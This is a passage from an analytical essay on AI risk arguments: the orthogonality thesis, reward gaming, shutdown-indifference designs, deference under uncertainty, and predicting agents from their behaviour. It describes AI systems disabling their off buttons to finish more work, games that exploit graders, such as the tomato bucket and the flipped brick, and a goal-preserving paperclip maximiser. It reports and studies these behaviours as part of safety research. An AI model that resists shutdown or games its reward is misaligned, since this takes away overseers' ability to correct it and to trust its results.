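Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching goals that somebody has supplied.

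Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They don't expect it to realise that winning by better play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary. A program that considers nothing beyond the board isn't a threat to humanity, but one that can think of robbing banks should also be able to question its goal.

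Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligent AI could question its goal but would rarely have a reason to change it. Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips asks whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching to conservation would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would have a reason to switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed goals, and promised to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

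On this view, the Go machine can understand ethics as well as anyone. If someone shows it that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments, it can agree and carry on, because it cares only about Go. Häggström allows that objective moral truths might change this, but only if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them and knowing them would compel it to act on them. Philosophers dispute whether such truths exist and whether either condition holds. Even a perfectly moral AI might not spare us, because objective morality might not favour human survival.

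Häggström is right that understanding morality doesn't guarantee caring about it. But the paperclip example assumes the agent judges everything by one stable final goal, and Häggström admits this makes part of the reply circular. If Grietzer is right about practices, a rational agent needn't have such a goal.

That still wouldn't make AI safe. An AI that revises its goals is reassuring only if the revisions are good for people, and Müller and Cannon don't show that they would be. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

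### Warnings that don't depend on coherence

A danger can be real even if one argument for it fails. According to *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia's November 2026 report on the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience that he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

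An AI can learn to earn reward without doing the intended task, even if it satisfies none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Thorstad describes a program that was supposed to water tomatoes and lost points for each dry tomato it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another program was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end.

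Thorstad doubts that such failures will scale up to catastrophe, because language models understand instructions much better than these simple systems did. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

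This is decent evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what a model would do when its training rewards something else. An AI that games its grader may still know what the grader intended.

Christiano's warning that AI could go from gaming tests to taking over depends on two further premises. The AI must be able to overpower people, and its training must have led it to do things like taking control. We can assess those premises only with evidence about training, security and the abilities of particular systems. A proof that the AI has incomplete preferences wouldn't help much. Evidence that its errors are erratic wouldn't help much either, since, according to the hot mess study, erratic AI could cause something like an industrial accident.

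### What a machine is and what it can do

Jaeger and other critics argue, broadly, that general intelligence requires real agency or creativity, and that machines can't be generally intelligent because they have neither.

This conclusion follows if "general intelligence" includes real agency by definition, but a machine might still do every job a person can. If the term means only the ability to do those jobs, the premise that it requires real agency is a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

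Biologists can reasonably ask whether viruses are alive, and many say they aren't, partly because viruses have no metabolism of their own. The answer wouldn't have helped anyone predict the death toll from smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century.

The same goes for creativity. Mathematicians have the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Alpöge, whether or not Claude's work on it counts as creative.

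A claim about what machines are can imply limits on what they can do if it comes with a mechanism. For example, if machines couldn't decide which problems were worth solving, we would expect a machine left alone for a year to do poor research. But a laboratory could get around that by employing one person to choose problems for a thousand machines. Even a real obstacle doesn't show that general AI is far off unless there is also reason to think it will take a long time to overcome.

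### An AI that doesn't mind the off switch

If capable agents don't need to rank every pair of options, designers might deliberately build an AI that leaves some pairs unranked. Thornley has proposed doing this so that the AI won't resist being shut down.

Ordinary preferences make it difficult to design a useful agent that won't interfere with its own shutdown button. As Benavoli and colleagues report, Thornley proved that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers someone to press it will try to get it pressed. Thornley also proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

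Thornley proposes training an AI to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. In a made-up example, an AI writes reports, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will switch it off at noon. Otherwise it runs until evening. It could skip one report and spend part of the morning disabling its off button, which would cut the chance of a noon shutdown to 1%.

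| Choice | Reports if it stops at noon | Reports if it runs until evening | Chance of stopping at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 50% |
| Disable the button | 2 | 7 | 1% |

An AI that maximises the expected number of reports disables the button, because doing so gives an expected 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 7 = 6.95 reports, while leaving it alone gives only 5.5. Thornley's AI has no preference between stopping at noon with three reports and running until evening with seven. It only compares outcomes with the same stopping time. Leaving the button alone gives one more report whether it stops at noon or in the evening, so it leaves the button alone. It still works hard, because it prefers eight reports by evening to seven.

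This depends on disabling the button taking time or other resources. If it took none, the two rows would contain the same numbers of reports, and the AI would have no reason to leave the button alone. Thornley answers that resisting shutdown will always use up at least a little of some resource. But suppose disabling the button also gave the AI access to a faster computer, so that it could write 12 reports by evening. Disabling the button would then be worse if the AI stopped at noon and better if it ran until evening. The AI would have no preference between the two choices, and might make either.

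The gap could also make an AI neglect its own upkeep. If recharging a battery takes time, the same reasoning could lead a robot to skip recharging and run out of power at noon. Designers would have to limit the gap to shutdown by the button.

It's also unclear whether training would produce such a gap or whether the gap would last. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts suggests that an agent might fill it, though Thornley and Petersen have good replies. Even a working off switch protects people only if they notice a problem in time to use it.

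### An assistant that isn't sure what you want

Benavoli and colleagues take a different approach, building on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others. Their AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to learn. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

Suppose an AI is considering booking a trip for its user. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the trip is worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking it immediately has an expected utility of 2. If the AI asks first and the user agrees only if the trip is good, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Even if the user gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking still has an expected utility of 5.

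But if the AI is certain that the trip is worth 10, booking it is worth 10 and asking this fallible user is worth only 9, so it doesn't ask. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people make mistakes, an AI will defer to them only if it is uncertain what they want. In 1,000 simulations, an AI that kept only its best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred.

In the paper by Benavoli and colleagues, the incomplete preferences are the user's. A user who can't rank a week in Rome against a week in the Alps, but has to pick one, may answer differently on different days. An AI that assumes the user has a complete ranking will mistake this inconsistency for error, which makes it less willing to defer to the user. Benavoli and colleagues would let the user answer that the options aren't comparable.

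One proposal for shutdown is to give the AI a strict order of priorities. If obeying a shutdown instruction were worth 100 points and each finished task 10, an AI with eleven tasks left would score higher by ignoring it. The proposal therefore ranks obedience above any number of finished tasks, so the AI considers its tasks only when choosing between equally obedient options. This violates the continuity axiom, because no amount of finished work can make up for disobeying.

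Strict priorities are risky when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot whose top priority was never to kill anyone might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could end in a fatal accident. They consider shutdown an easier case because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, but a real off switch can also fail. An AI that put obedience above everything might spend all day testing its switch to reduce the chance of failure from 0.01% to 0.009%, like Bales's agent that keeps paying pennies to avoid tiny risks.

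The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong outside the paper's model, in which the AI has no aims of its own and learns from an honest user. The result about asking first also applies to an ordinary expected utility maximiser. So people who want AI to accept correction may not have to abandon expected utility. Making the AI less sure of its goal may work just as well.

### One record, two predictions

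Developers need to predict how any agent they build will behave in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this can be hard even if the agent maximises expected utility and observers can measure the utility it receives.

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how patients do on each. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two models of the disease that fit all the original data but make different predictions for the new patients.

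| Patients | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The AI gives the original patients B whichever model it has learned, so watching it treat them can't reveal which model it has. It will give the new patients B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second.

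Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice. Suppose 80% of the original patients on B already had the blood pressure in question and did well, while 50% of those on A had it and did badly. The second drug wouldn't change anything for those patients. B would therefore work for at least 80% of the new patients and A for at most 50%, so the AI won't choose A. In the first example, we can conclude from the data only that B works for at least 40% and A for at most 80%, so the AI could still choose either.

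If an AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. Any record of decisions is also compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, so observers can't tell from behaviour alone whether it believes this.

Predictions get worse under more realistic assumptions. If the AI overlooks small differences in expected utility, observers can rule out a choice only when it is much worse than another option. If the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for the patient's health, observers also need to know how closely the stand-in is related to health. Otherwise, they can't rule out anything. Watching the AI in several environments helps, because fewer models of the world fit everything it has done.
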